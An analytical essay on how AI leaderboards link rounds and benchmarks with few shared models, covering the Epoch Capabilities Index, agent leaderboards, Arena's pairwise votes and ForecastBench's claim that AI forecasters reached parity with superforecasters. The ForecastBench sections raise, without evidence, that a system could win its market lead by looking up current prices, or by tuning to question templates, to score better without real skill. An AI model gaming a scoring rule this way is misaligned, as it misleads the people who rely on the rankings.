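The error runs in the same direction in model rankings because the algebra is the same. If strong models seem to have faced hard rounds, a leaderboard operator should check the links between rounds before explaining the pattern, since the similar pattern in North Carolina was probably an artifact of sparse links.

Checking connectivity is as useful for a leaderboard as for a labor market, and it is easier. An operator with four rounds can count the bridge models at each link between rounds, then remove each model in turn and see which ranks change.

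Kline's reassuring result about discarded firms doesn't carry over, because those firms were small and a weakly connected round may not be.

The large-sample guarantees don't apply to a leaderboard, which has only tens of models and a handful of rounds. The corrected variance of firm effects in Veneto, 0.024, has a standard error of only 0.0006 because errors average out over 42,489 firms. If the standard error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of firms, it would be about 0.06 with four firms, more than twice the estimate.

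## Leaderboards that join many capability benchmarks

Several rankings of AI models start from an incomplete table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Each benchmark corresponds to a round, and models with scores on more than one benchmark are the bridges. These tables have far more bridges than a four-round leaderboard, but they are often unevenly spread. Evaluators have little reason to run old models on hard new benchmarks, or new models on benchmarks that have become too easy, so few scores connect models released years apart.

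### One scale for 38 benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They predict every benchmark score from an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]))

C(m) is the capability of model m, D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a(b) is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply it separates models. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so an easy benchmark doesn't have to raise every model's score by the same number of points.

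The data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 quantities to estimate, with about five scores per quantity.

Giving each benchmark its own slope accounts for stretched scales, but it requires at least two bridge models of different ability, because one model can't reveal a stretch. The analyst needs a third to check the result.

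Ho and colleagues left out every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, to increase the overlap. This rule removes models whose estimated capability would depend on very few scores, but it doesn't guarantee a link between old and new benchmarks. A model with four scores, all on benchmarks from 2025, doesn't connect those benchmarks with older ones.

When a model had results from several evaluation settings, they kept the highest score. This may also favor models with more recorded settings, which have more chances to score high by luck.

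### What the penalty does where links are weak

A bridge model's score provides little information about a benchmark's difficulty when it is near 0% or 100%. A small change in capability changes a score of 98% only 8% as much as it changes a score of 50%. Least squares weights a score by the square of that sensitivity, so it takes about 160 scores of 98% to estimate a benchmark's difficulty as precisely as one score of 50%. A count of shared models can therefore greatly overstate the strength of a link. Ho and colleagues note that few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and that their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high and much less certain than their estimates for other benchmarks.

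The fit also includes an L2 penalty with a strength of 0.1, which pulls the estimates toward zero by adding a multiple of their squares to the quantity the fit minimizes. Like other kinds of shrinkage, this matters most where there are few informative scores.

In the extreme case, the table splits into two groups that share no models or benchmarks. The scores contain no information about how far apart the groups are, so only the penalty determines the gap. If the penalty applies equally to capabilities and difficulties, the total penalty is smallest when the capabilities and difficulties in each group together average zero. The fit would then place both groups at the same level, even if one contained models from 2020 and the other models from 2025.

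With a weak link, the result is a compromise. Suppose each group contains N capabilities and difficulties, and the bridge models suggest that the groups are G units apart on average. If the squared errors grow by K for a one-unit departure from G, and by the square of the distance for larger ones, a penalty of strength λ gives:

estimated gap = G × K / (K + λN/2)

If λN/2 equals K, the estimated gap is half of G. If both groups then double in size without any new bridge models, it falls to a third of G. The penalty therefore makes progress look slower when few bridge models link the generations, as did the assumption in the earlier shrinkage example that newcomers are no better on average than older models.

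How much this matters depends on how well the real table is connected. Ho and colleagues tested many of their choices, but they didn't report results for other penalty strengths. A simple test would be to refit the data with half the penalty and again with twice the penalty. If the gap between old and new models changed, the penalty would be partly determining it.

Their error bars don't settle the question either. Each bar shows how far a model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse. If everything else stayed fixed during that test, the bar leaves out the link error, the uncertainty about how hard the benchmarks are. The 5% threshold also doesn't correspond to any particular confidence level. With 1,324 scores and 253 estimates, it amounts to about seven standard errors, counting only the uncertainty that comes from the model's own scores. Adding results for unrelated models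 would make the bars longer, measured in those standard errors, because 5% of a larger total error is a larger amount.

An interval on the Epoch Capabilities Index is useful for comparing an old model with a new one only if it also lets the benchmark difficulties vary. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can't easily calculate the part of the interval due to sampling, because Epoch releases an average for each benchmark and not the results for individual tasks.

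The ranking of the top models is sensitive to small errors. In the 2025 fit, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the leading models improved by about 0.55 units per year. A 0.2-unit error in a link would therefore equal more than four months of progress.

### Ranking agents or the models inside them

Agent leaderboards need a second kind of link, between scaffolds. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, and a weak model in a good scaffold can beat a strong model in a poor one. To rank the models themselves, an analyst has to remove the scaffold's effect, which requires models that ran in more than one scaffold.

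Hardy and colleagues analyzed 29,923 task attempts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which used 13 scaffolds. One scaffold ran on eight of the nine benchmarks, and a second shared scaffold connected the ninth to the others.

They measured reliability, the variance of the differences that would persist under new conditions divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. It runs from 0 to 1. Which differences count as noise depends on the question. An advantage that comes from the scaffold is noise if a company wants to know which model is better in general, but not if it wants to buy a complete agent, because the scaffold is part of the purchase.

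| Benchmark | Tasks | Complete agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
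| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

Reliability is at least 0.935 for complete agents on every benchmark, but ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models inside them. The same scores can therefore be reliable for ranking agents but nearly useless for ranking models.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. The second estimate has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58, so changing the scaffold could scramble the ranking completely or only partly.

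### Why unlimited tasks add so little

On a single benchmark with n tasks and k scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking is:

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + e/(nk))

M is the variance of lasting differences between models. T is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, S is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and e is the remaining randomness. As the number of tasks n grows, T/n and e/(nk) shrink toward zero, but S/k stays the same. With unlimited tasks, the reliability is M / (M + S/k), which can only be improved by increasing the number of scaffolds k.

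Adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability most on τ-bench Airline, from 0.572 to 0.669. By the formula, tasks cause roughly a third of the noise there and scaffolds cause the rest. On Online-Mind2Web, tasks cause only about 4% of the noise, so adding more to the existing 300 would barely improve reliability.

Some benchmarks provide little data for separating model differences from scaffold differences. On USACO, a set of programming problems, 13 models appeared in 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model can have run in both of the benchmark's scaffolds. The difference between its two results mixes the general advantage of one scaffold with how well that particular model works with it, and no other model can help separate the two. The estimate of 0.375 must therefore depend heavily on the prior. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two models ran in both scaffolds.

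Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that single benchmarks have too few scaffolds to measure all these effects precisely. Their conclusion about adding tasks is safer than the estimates of model reliability. On USACO, which has 307 tasks, the reliability for complete agents is already 0.994, so more tasks would remove very little sampling error, regardless of how the remaining differences divide between models and scaffolds.

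Adding benchmarks raises reliability more than adding tasks to one benchmark, because it averages out each model's advantages on particular benchmarks. For the same number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

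These projections assume a balanced design, in which every model takes the same benchmarks in the same number of scaffolds. On the real leaderboard, most models have results on only some benchmarks, so their ranking also depends on the links between benchmarks.

### Rankings from pairwise votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. Each AI model i has a strength π(i), and the formula is:

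chance that i beats j = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

The log-odds of a win are then the difference between the logarithms of the two models' strengths. There is no round effect to estimate, because both models answer the same prompt and a hard prompt is hard for both. If models A and C are never compared directly, the ranking compares them through shared opponents.

These chains work only if the models' relative strengths stay the same as the prompts change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A multilingual model that left the site in 2023 would have a record based mostly on English prompts.

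*The Leaderboard Illusion* includes a simulation of this problem with four models, two kinds of task and 2,000 matches. The first half of the matches used mostly one kind of task and the second half mostly the other. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but 20% on the second. When D left halfway through, its heavy losses stayed in the record, with no later matches to offset them. A and D ended up lower, and B and C higher, than they did when all four models stayed, so D's withdrawal also changed the order of the remaining models.

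The simulation uses an extreme change in relative strength, so it can't show how large the error is on the real site. The audit did find that the site had withdrawn or almost stopped showing about 88% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

### The operators' reply and later changes

Much of the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* concerned private testing, in which some developers tested many versions of a model and published only the best one. In the audit, two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Simulations in the audit showed that choosing the best of many versions could raise a score by tens of points or more.

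Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. By its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped.

The audit and Arena were partly measuring different things. The audit's simulation included real differences in quality between versions, and a developer that releases the best version has earned that part of the gain. Arena's figure concerns the part due to luck. The 17-point gap between the two copies is also consistent with luck, since it is only about 1.1 standard errors. But four models fell within that gap, so luck can account for a difference of several places on the leaderboard.

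The reply didn't address the simulations of withdrawn models and sparse comparisons, although Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, provides for a public list of them. Arena now treats scores from private tests as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. It has also published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can examine part of the network of matches.

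The policy still allows Arena to retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. According to the policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for pairs that meet too rarely by counting their votes more heavily, but it can't supply the missing matches between a retired model and models added later, or show how the retired model would handle today's prompts.

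Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Prompts in these chats were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. Arena found two new biases in the votes, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same organization as the model used earlier in the chat. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit, but neither term corrects for the change in prompts.

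In July, Arena recalculated the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. If a model has changed, discarding its old votes prevents it from distorting the links between its old and new opponents, but also removes those links.

### Thirty models under six match schedules

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, simulated 30 models with a known true order. They compared six schedules: uniform, Swiss, stratified, popularity-based, single-hub and multi-hub. A Swiss schedule pairs models with similar records, while a hub schedule runs most comparisons through one or a few central models. They also varied the mix of pairwise votes and direct scores, and ran 50 trials of each combination.

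Their method combines votes and scores in one model and corrects for the biases of the AI judges that produce them. In almost all settings, it recovered the true order better than raw win rates or average scores did. The difference was largest with the Swiss, stratified and multiple-hub schedules, where the accuracy of these simpler measures leveled off well below that of the combined method.

Win rates fail to rank models in a Swiss schedule because strong models meet strong opponents and weak models meet weak ones, so every model wins about half the time. Adding matches makes these win rates more precise but no more informative.

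The results support adjusting for opponents and judges, but they don't isolate the effect of thin links. The simulation used raw averages as its baseline, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would already have adjusted for opponents' strength. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from that adjustment and how much from correcting the judges' biases.

Katoch and colleagues compared their corrected ranking with an ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking on real data from MT-Bench, a set of conversations that AI models judge. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they disagreed about one pair of models in ten. (Kendall's correlation is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair.) One source of disagreement was the schedule. The model claude-v1 appeared second much more often than first, while llama-13b appeared first much more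 often than second, so any preference of the judge for one position would favor one of these models. But the estimated preference for the second position was uncertain, and its interval included zero.

### What simulations, refits and outside data can show

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true order and can measure the error. The result applies to a real leaderboard only if the simulated pattern of missing scores resembles the real one. To test whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in progress, Ho and colleagues gave each simulated model a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept the scores between 5% and 95%. Even with benchmarks chosen at random, the method reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Real developers choose which benchmarks to report, so the links in real data may be fewer and less random.

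Refitting real data shows which results depend on the analyst's choices. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units per year, almost the same as with all benchmarks included, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Relaxing the minimum number of benchmarks per model gave similar results overall, but more models received implausibly high or low capability estimates. Changing the benchmark that defines the scale also made little difference, but this is weak evidence about the links, because without a penalty the change would only shift and stretch the whole scale.

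Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 had a larger effect, lowering the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units per year. Progress may have been slower in those years, but the early data are sparse, and a penalty that pulls thinly linked generations together would also lower the rate. The refit alone can't show which explanation is right.

Hardy and colleagues refitted their statistical model without each AI model in turn. Lasting differences between AI models accounted for 2.8% to 3.6% of the total variance in every refit. The size of those differences is therefore well supported, but individual ranks may not be stable, because many neighboring models had close to an even chance of being in either order.

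Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the reliability of the combined ranking more than removing any other benchmark. Most of its contribution came from a scaffold that had weaker connections than the leaderboard's main scaffold but separated the models especially clearly. A link is useful only if the tests on each side can tell models apart, so the number of links alone does not show how reliable the ranking is.

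Refits share the same data, so checking for an error common to all of it requires outside data. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data.

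Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress appeared to rise in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year. A faulty link between Epoch's benchmarks could produce a jump that resembles faster progress if it made all later models look too good. But METR had found a similar acceleration in time horizons on its own tasks, which makes a faulty link a less likely explanation.

A second comparison is less independent. Krsteski and colleagues calculated capability scores from open data on 30 agent benchmarks, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. At least six of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, also appear in the data that Ho and colleagues used, so an unusual result on one of those could affect both rankings in the same way.

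High correlations across a wide range of models are also weak evidence that close comparisons are correct. Moving every recent model up by 0.2 units could leave the correlation almost unchanged while changing many comparisons between recent models and slightly older ones.

Hardy and colleagues tested their ranking on four benchmarks that they had not used to estimate it. The table gives its Kendall correlation with each, and that of a simple average of the leaderboard's scores:

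| Outside benchmark | Models | Simple average | Estimated model effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| τ²-bench Core | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The estimated effects did better every time, which is the most direct evidence here that adjusting an incomplete table improves a ranking. However, the samples are small. With six models there are only 15 pairs, and the large difference on τ²-bench comes from four of them. SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench are also closely related to benchmarks in the leaderboard, so agreement with them is a weaker test than agreement with an unrelated benchmark.

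## ForecastBench: comparing forecasters who share no questions

ForecastBench ranks AI models alongside a group of people who forecast only in July 2024. Many of the models came out a year or two later and answered entirely different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the leaderboard, links the two groups using a two-way fixed-effects model for half of the questions and market prices for the other half. It publishes its data and code, so outsiders can examine both links.

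The people are superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched their accuracy. That claim depends on how well the two links hold over two years.

### The questions and the raw score

ForecastBench holds a round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes two kinds of question. Software uses statistical series to generate 250 dataset questions, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in the 30 days before a set date. Forecasting platforms supply the other 250, the market questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally in the overall score.

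The Brier score measures the error of a forecast:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

These scores depend far more on the questions than on the forecaster. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, attributes 62% of the variance in performance to question difficulty. In a panel of seven models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% to the question and 0.5% to the model, although seven models are too few to measure the model's share well. ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by raw Brier score, which worked while they all answered the same questions.

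### Subtracting the difficulty

Since 2025 the ranking has used a difficulty-adjusted score. In Murphy's notation, the score on question i is:

adjusted score = (p − o)² − γ(i) + γ̄

γ(i) is the estimated difficulty of the question, and γ̄ is an average difficulty that puts the result back on the familiar scale. A high γ means a hard question, because the Brier score measures error.

For dataset questions, γ(i) comes from a two-way fixed-effects model with an effect for each question instead of each round. But the links between rounds are the same as before, because entrants must answer at least 95% of the questions in a round. Least squares makes each forecaster's residuals sum to zero, so the average adjusted score is the model effect plus a constant.

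For market questions on the main board, γ(i) is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the price was 60%, a model forecast 70%, and the event happened. The model's Brier score is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16, so the model's adjusted score is −0.07 before the constant. On an easier question where the price was 95%, the model forecast 90%, and the event happened, the model has a better raw score, 0.01, but a worse adjusted score, +0.0075.

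ForecastBench has two boards that estimate the difficulty of market questions differently. The tournament board, which includes the superforecasters and allows search, tools and combinations of models, uses market prices. The baseline board, which tests models without such help, uses regression. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the published difficulty files over five days in August 2026. All 2,987 market-question difficulties changed on the baseline board and none on the tournament board. A regression re-estimates every question when new results arrive, whereas a market's error is final once the question resolves.

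### What a market price can replace

A market price is an outside anchor because it does not depend on which models took part. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score before the constant is applied is therefore −0.0173, and results from later rounds cannot change it.

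The anchor removes sparse bridging but still relies on the assumption that a bridge forecaster's skill stays the same. The market is in effect a single bridge forecaster, with a price for every question in every round. If prices had become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because better-informed traders had joined, each later forecaster would look too weak by the same amount. This would not be detectable from the market's average error, which depends on both the difficulty of the questions and the accuracy of the prices.

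Scores also depend on which day's price a system uses. ForecastBench shows entrants a price from about ten days before the due date but scores them against the price on the due date. Over 3,175 questions, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the older price and 0.0767 for the newer one, so a system that looks up the current price can lower its Brier score by about 0.0076 without any forecasting skill.

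Many entrants stay close to the market. Bastani and colleagues reported that forecasts from GPT-4.5, the best AI model on the leaderboard in October 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. The institute also runs its own models with and without the price in the prompt. Dominus found that their median score on the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100 with higher scores better, was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9. The market half of the ranking therefore mainly measures how much a forecaster gains or loses by departing from the price.

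Subtracting the market's whole error also assumes that forecasters' errors rise as much as the market's on harder questions. Dominus found that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only 0.67, so the adjustment gives too much credit on hard questions. The superforecasters' market questions were harder than average by this measure, with a market error of 0.1003 against 0.0769 for the whole pool. If their errors rose with difficulty at the same rate as the average forecaster's, the adjustment would overstate their performance by about 0.008, nearly half of their margin over the market.

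But the superforecasters are better than the average entrant, and strong forecasters respond differently from average ones. Dominus recalculated the superforecasters' expected score from the 90 strongest entries, allowing for how close the prices on their questions were to 0 or 100%. The correction was only 0.0006, in the superforecasters' favor. This check accounts for how uncertain the prices were beforehand, but not for how many surprising outcomes followed.

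### The chain back to July 2024

Dataset questions have no market price, so the comparison with the superforecasters has to go through other forecasters. Bastani and colleagues say that the adjusted score can fairly compare any two forecasters, even if they had no questions in common. But they warn that the comparison between GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and the superforecasters is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models" because the two shared no questions. Under the scoring rule, this is true only of the dataset half, since the market half uses prices to make the comparison.

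Neighboring rounds are well connected. Dominus analyzed 2,065 sets of forecasts from 572 entries over 33 rounds, or about 63 entries per round. But the average entry took part in fewer than four rounds, and the superforecasters in only one. Many entries are versions of the same model with different prompts, so their errors are probably related and they provide fewer independent bridges than there are entries.

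According to Dominus, the institute leaves a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. This limits the bias from out-of-date bridge models, which make newcomers look too strong, but it also makes the chain longer by removing the bridges that span the most time.

Any model that took part in July 2024 had a training cutoff before then, so it can't help estimate the difficulty of rounds after July 2025. A chain from the superforecasters to a system that first took part in May 2026 therefore needs at least two bridge models. If models typically enter six months after their training cutoff, each can cover only six months, and the chain needs four. A model's knowledge gets older even within a year of its cutoff, so some ageing bias can remain at each step, and these biases would add up in the same direction.

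The chain starts with human forecasters, but the intermediate forecasters are AI models. Suppose many of the July 2024 dataset questions confused the AI models of the time but were easy for people. The regression would rate those questions as hard, making the superforecasters look better than they are. The opposite mix would make them look worse. The superforecasters have results from only one round, so this effect can't average out, however many models take part later.

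### Two rounds and three bridges

Murphy's published results show how much bridge forecasters can disagree, even over two weeks. They cover 100 dataset questions from each of two rounds in 2025. Grok 4.20, an xAI model, took part only in the first round, and Foresight-32B, a specialized forecasting model, only in the second. Three forecasters have results for both rounds: Murphy's own agent, BLF, which answered the questions afterwards with restricted search; a system from the company Cassi AI; and a simple rule that forecasts from past frequencies.

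The scores are on the Brier Index, which ForecastBench adopted in March 2026. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | 26 October | 9 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 62.4 | 63.1 | +0.7 |
| Cassi | 61.8 | 57.4 | −4.4 |
| Past frequencies | 56.7 | 59.9 | +3.2 |
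| Grok 4.20 | 61.4 | – | – |
| Foresight-32B | – | 57.6 | – |

With BLF as the only bridge, Grok leads Foresight by 4.5 points. With the simple rule as the bridge, Grok leads by 7.0, and with Cassi, Foresight leads by 0.6. Averaging the three bridges gives Grok a lead of 3.6 points. But the bridges' scores changed by such different amounts between rounds that a 95% interval for the difference between the rounds runs from about −10 to +10 points.

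The three bridges are unusually different from one another, and ForecastBench has many more. If sixty independent bridges varied as much as these three, the standard error of the round difference would be about 0.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the three. Murphy avoids the problem by comparing BLF with each rival only on questions that both answered, and warns that comparing leaderboard scores from different question sets is approximate.

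### What the simulation tested

The institute checked its adjustment by simulating forecasters of known skill. Dominus reports these results from its methodology report, as Spearman correlations between the estimated and true rankings (1 means the same order):

| Scoring method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer Score, relative to other forecasters on the same question | 0.81 |
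| Brier Skill Score, relative to a reference forecast | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

This is good evidence for adjusting scores when forecasters answer different questions. Some scenarios also tested the market anchor, by giving forecasters questions on which the gap between the market's difficulty and the forecasters' difficulty was larger or smaller than usual.

The human group took part once, and a chain of short-lived models links it to entrants two years later. None of the scenarios Dominus describes has a link this thin. Even if one did, a rank correlation over all forecasters would hardly reflect an error in that link. If a ranking of 100 forecasters is perfect except that the true leader appears in 21st place, the correlation is still above 0.99. A more relevant simulation would copy the real pattern of entries, let the bridge models age, and record the error in the one-time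 group's score.

The institute also examined how soon rankings settle, and now waits 50 days before adding a model to the main board. According to Dominus, market rankings level off after that time at a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the top quarter stay there. A preliminary board shows results sooner, but only for dataset questions. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board in March 2026, but only one still did in mid-April.

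Waiting reduces the error from having too few resolved questions. It does much less to reduce error in the link to 2024, because that error shifts all the models in a new round together and leaves their order stable.

### The parity claim of July 2026

Earlier projections had the superforecasters' lead lasting longer. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. A linear trend projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues reported scores of 0.086 and 0.103 and moved the projected date to March 2027, or May 2027 if the trend is fitted to the Brier Index.

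A leaderboard from April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, still had the superforecasters clearly ahead of Cassi's best entry:

| | Superforecasters | 95% interval | Cassi | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset questions | 63.9 | 62.6–65.2 | 61.5 | 60.8–62.2 |
| Market questions | 80.3 | 76.3–85.8 | 75.8 | 73.5–78.7 |
| Overall | 70.9 | 69.2–72.7 | 67.9 | 66.9–69.0 |

Converting these figures back to Brier scores shows that the dataset questions supplied slightly less than half of the overall lead. So that share depended on the chain of models, and the rest depended on market prices.

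Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A newer Cassi system led the AI entries. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, so the institute could not reject the hypothesis for any of them. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

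Failing to find a statistically significant difference between a model and the superforecasters is weaker evidence than showing that they perform equally well. The superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions, and a less precise human score makes a difference harder to detect. But imprecision can't be the whole explanation, since nearly the same human data was enough in April to distinguish the superforecasters from every leading AI entry.

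The p-values may also understate the uncertainty, because resampling questions can capture chance variation in which questions were asked but not an error that all the bridge models share, such as knowledge that gradually goes out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the comparison extrapolates from 2024 and becomes less reliable over time, and that the overlapping intervals fit parity better than an AI lead.

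### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the parity claim, objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with a fixed snapshot of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. If the question difficulties are right, a 2026 model can be fairly compared with the superforecasters of 2024, so the snapshot's age does not by itself bias the comparison. However, the institute has no second human result to check those difficulties against.

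Other objections concern what the human score represents. The superforecasters had many questions and little time, and they worked mostly alone, although research on superforecasting found that teams do better. Good Judgment says that about eight people answered each question on average, compared with at least 16 in its usual work. These objections suggest that the 2024 score understates what superforecasters can do, but they would apply even if everyone had answered the same questions.

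One valid objection to the comparison over time is that developers can now study the dataset questions' templates and sources, which the superforecasters first saw in 2024. If new systems are tuned to those templates and the older bridge models were not, the new systems will have better adjusted scores without being better forecasters in general. The regression can't separate the effect of this tuning from an improvement in general forecasting ability.

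Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems merely copy market prices. This matters for the market result because the lead is so small.

### The August reanalysis

Dominus recalculated the market results from 423,396 resolved forecasts. A negative adjusted score means a forecaster did better than the price on the due date:

| | Superforecasters | Cassi, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted market score | −0.0173 | −0.0220 |
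| 95% interval | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Published Brier Index | 75.6 | 76.6 |

Cassi's lead is 0.0047, less than the 0.0076 gap between the newer price and the older one. Cassi could therefore have gained its whole lead by looking up current prices. Nobody outside Cassi knows whether it did, and the superforecasters could have looked them up too.

Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters each did significantly better in a single test, which Dominus considers fair because others had singled them out before the analysis. Neither result shows which of the two is better.

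The reanalysis also found a problem with comparing published scores from different dates. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed. The Brier Index adds back the average difficulty of all resolved market questions before taking the square root, and that average had risen by 36.9%. This does not affect the ranking of scores from the same day, but a reader who compared an AI model's August score with the superforecasters' April score would underrate the model by almost 5 points.

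### Comparisons that need no chain

The forecasting platform Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions each season, so it does not need to estimate question difficulty. In the summer 2026 season, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

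The people, questions and AI systems here differ from ForecastBench's, so the results can't confirm its human score. But they show the gap between humans and AI narrowing similarly on shared questions, which makes it less likely that a faulty chain produced all of ForecastBench's apparent parity. Four individual professionals still ranked above every AI system.

The best check on the chain would be a second superforecaster round on ForecastBench. Conference slides from the project, ForecastBench (2025), describe periodic surveys of superforecasters, but the human score still comes only from 2024. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round for fall 2026, but it does not appear to have published results by early December.

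Such a round would compare superforecasters and current AI systems on the same questions, without a chain between them. It would also make the superforecasters a bridge between 2024 and 2026. If their new dataset score is better than their old one, the chain probably underrated them and made recent models look too strong by comparison.

If the new round is about as precise as the first, the superforecasters' dataset score would have to change by more than about 0.013 Brier points to be statistically significant, judging by the width of the April interval. On market questions the threshold would be about 0.024, which is larger than their margin over the market. A change could also come from a different panel, or from superforecasters who now consult AI models. To separate these causes from an error in the chain, the institute would need some of the original forecasters to work under the original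 conditions.

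## How far safety leaderboards can be compared across rounds

ForecastBench fits a two-way model across rounds, but none of the safety rankings below does. Some don't need one yet, because every AI model takes the same tests. Others change their tests, attackers or judges from round to round and publish the scores without adjusting for difficulty.

### One set of tests for every model

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 models on five safety benchmarks, which cover risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. Developers' own reports had covered only some of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, but the project scored them all. A hard benchmark therefore lowers every model's average, so the ranking needs no bridge models.

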